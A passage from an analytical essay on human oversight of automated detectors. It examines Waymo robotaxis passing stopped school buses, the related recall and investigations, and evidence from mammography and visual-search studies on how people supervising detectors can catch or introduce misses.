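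Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. After stopping, the Waymo car sent the company's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to the Waymo car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

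Shepardson (2026) wrote in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to send a query. In its account, the NTSB gives the order of events but doesn't say that one caused the other.

The car was already responding correctly when it queried the agent, so the failure belongs to $d$ in the formula, where a person cancels a correct response. A wrong "yes" would have kept an empty car waiting until the bus moved off, while the wrong "no" sent it past children boarding a bus. Because the second mistake is so much worse, a single "no" should not have been enough to release the car. Waymo could require a second agent to agree, or keep the car stopped for as long as its sensors detect any sign of an extended stop arm.

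The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered "No". The picture may have been poor, the stop arms may have been out of view, or the agent may have been used to clearing similar questions quickly.

### Before and after the recall

Waymo cars had been passing stopped school buses since at least September 2025, but the earlier cases seem to have had a different cause. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes one in Atlanta on 22 September. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to pupils who were getting off, and continued along its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Since the cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought there had very likely been other such incidents.

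Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted in December. Its cars are designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted the movements of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with this release, which would answer Koopman's question of whether the fault was old or new.

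Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of these may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix. The district also asked Waymo to stop operating near schools while pupils were arriving and leaving, but Waymo refused.

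The count kept rising. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported 23 incidents in Austin by late January and nine in Atlanta since May 2025. If any of the Atlanta incidents happened before late August, the August release can't explain them. The fix also could not have prevented the January event in Austin, where the car drove on because a person had given it a wrong answer.

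On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after the company finished installing the fix. Most of the 23 Austin incidents happened before that, so NHTSA presumably knows of many others. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents. The NTSB is investigating every aspect of the January event and the similar ones in Austin, and has not yet determined a probable cause.

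Waymo has said since December 2025 that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, its chief safety officer called their performance "superior to human drivers" and said people in Austin used to pass school buses illegally more than 10,000 times a year. The January event slightly supports this claim, since five human drivers passed the same bus and the Waymo car had at least stopped.

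But comparing Waymo's cars with people requires violation rates. If people commit 10,000 violations a year, they commit about 5,000 in half a year. Waymo's cars committed 23 from the start of the school year to January, or about one violation in 200. To do better than people, they would have to make up more than one in 200 of the vehicles that meet a stopped school bus. That share would have to be higher still if human violations have fallen, as Waymo acknowledges they have. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country, but it hasn't published the figures needed to check the claim for Austin. Koopman's rough estimate that the cars do perhaps ten times worse than people can't be checked without those figures either.

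### Remedies and their evidence

One way to keep the absence of an alert from influencing people is to have them commit to an answer before they see the detector's output. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, radiologists could revise their reports after seeing the software's interpretation. They added about 24 calcifications and 11 masses per 1,000 breasts, but the area under the ROC curve rose only from 0.830 to 0.840, well within the margin of error. The method requires a full reading of every case, and the study doesn't show whether radiologists are less careful in the first reading when they know that help is coming. It also doesn't suit pool monitoring, where the lifeguard and the camera have to work at the same time.

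Another approach is to involve the second reader only in doubtful cases. When the same mammography study used the software only for uncertain cases, the area was 0.843, practically the same as when it was available for every case. That would save effort without an obvious loss. Similarly, in the MASAI trial, a second radiologist read only the mammograms with the highest risk score. But referral can't help with events that a detector misses with high confidence. Suppose a detector misses ten events and refers cases that include six of them. If the person catches five of the six, five events are still missed, including four that nobody looked at. The Waymo car did refer an uncertain case to a person, which shows that the success of a referral also depends on what that person can see and on what happens after a wrong answer.

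Supervisors can make rare events seem more common by planting some, as airports do with projected images of weapons, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and others to reduce misses of rare targets. Making people search in pairs or answer more slowly didn't work. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, reduced misses, and they also increased false alarms. In a simulated breast screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted targets led people to find more of the real ones, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. Planted events may mostly make people more willing to report a target. That could still be worthwhile for a lifeguard, who can check a dark shape in a few seconds, but probably not in cancer screening.

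Rotating the people who monitor has only indirect support. The decline in the flight simulation appeared after about 20 minutes, which suggests relieving people at least that often, but the experiment varied the automation's reliability and did not test replacing the person watching. It gives stronger evidence for having one person do nothing but monitor, because people with no other task kept noticing the misses.

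This also supports staffing a site as if the alarm might not work. A pool that needs three lifeguards to watch all of the water still needs three after it installs cameras, until a test shows that fewer can do the job. If a manager removes one because the system can page the others, those two have to rely on alarms for part of the water, and nobody may be watching where the cameras miss a swimmer.

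More time helps people respond to a problem but may not help them notice it. A lifeguard with ten extra seconds can reach a swimmer further away, but in the laboratory, answering more slowly did not help people find rare targets. In Austin the car was standing still and could have kept waiting, so nobody needed to answer quickly. Designers should work out how long the whole response takes and choose a state where the machine can safely wait until someone is sure.

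### An experiment at the site

To find out whether a person adds protection, a site has to measure how often that person catches events the detector has missed, during ordinary work and with the detector running. Testing the person without the detector isn't enough, because it leaves out how the absence of an alert affects them. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely plant known cases as part of quality control, and their method needs only a small change for this purpose. The hospital would collect cases of cancer that its own software had missed, give them fictitious names, and add them to the normal workload a few at a time, with the software's usual output attached. Someone outside the reading room would keep reports on the planted cases out of the real records.

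The hospital also needs planted cases that the software flags correctly, to measure how many of them people dismiss. The person reduces the total number of misses only if

$$m(1-h) > (1-m)\,d.$$

If the software misses 10% of cancers and the radiologists catch half of those, they must dismiss fewer than about 5.6% of its correct alarms to find more cancers than the software would alone. If it misses only 1% and they still catch half, the limit falls to about 0.5%, so people have to be much more careful about overruling a good detector than a poor one. By the rule of three, showing that they stay below 0.5% would take about 600 correct alarms with no dismissals. Measuring $h$, the share of misses that people catch, also takes many cases. If radiologists catch 25 of 50 planted misses, the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 64%, and a cautious safety case should use 36%.

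A pool can run a similar test by sinking a dummy during normal hours with the camera alarm secretly switched off, while extra lifeguards who know about the test guard the swimmers. Timing how long the uninformed lifeguards take to reach the dummy shows how much protection they provide when the cameras fail. Waymo could mix recorded scenes of school buses, with and without active signals, into its remote agents' ordinary questions and count both missed signals and false reports of signals. If it also randomly gave some agents a single wide picture and others several views with a short video, it could learn whether better information would have prevented the wrong "No".
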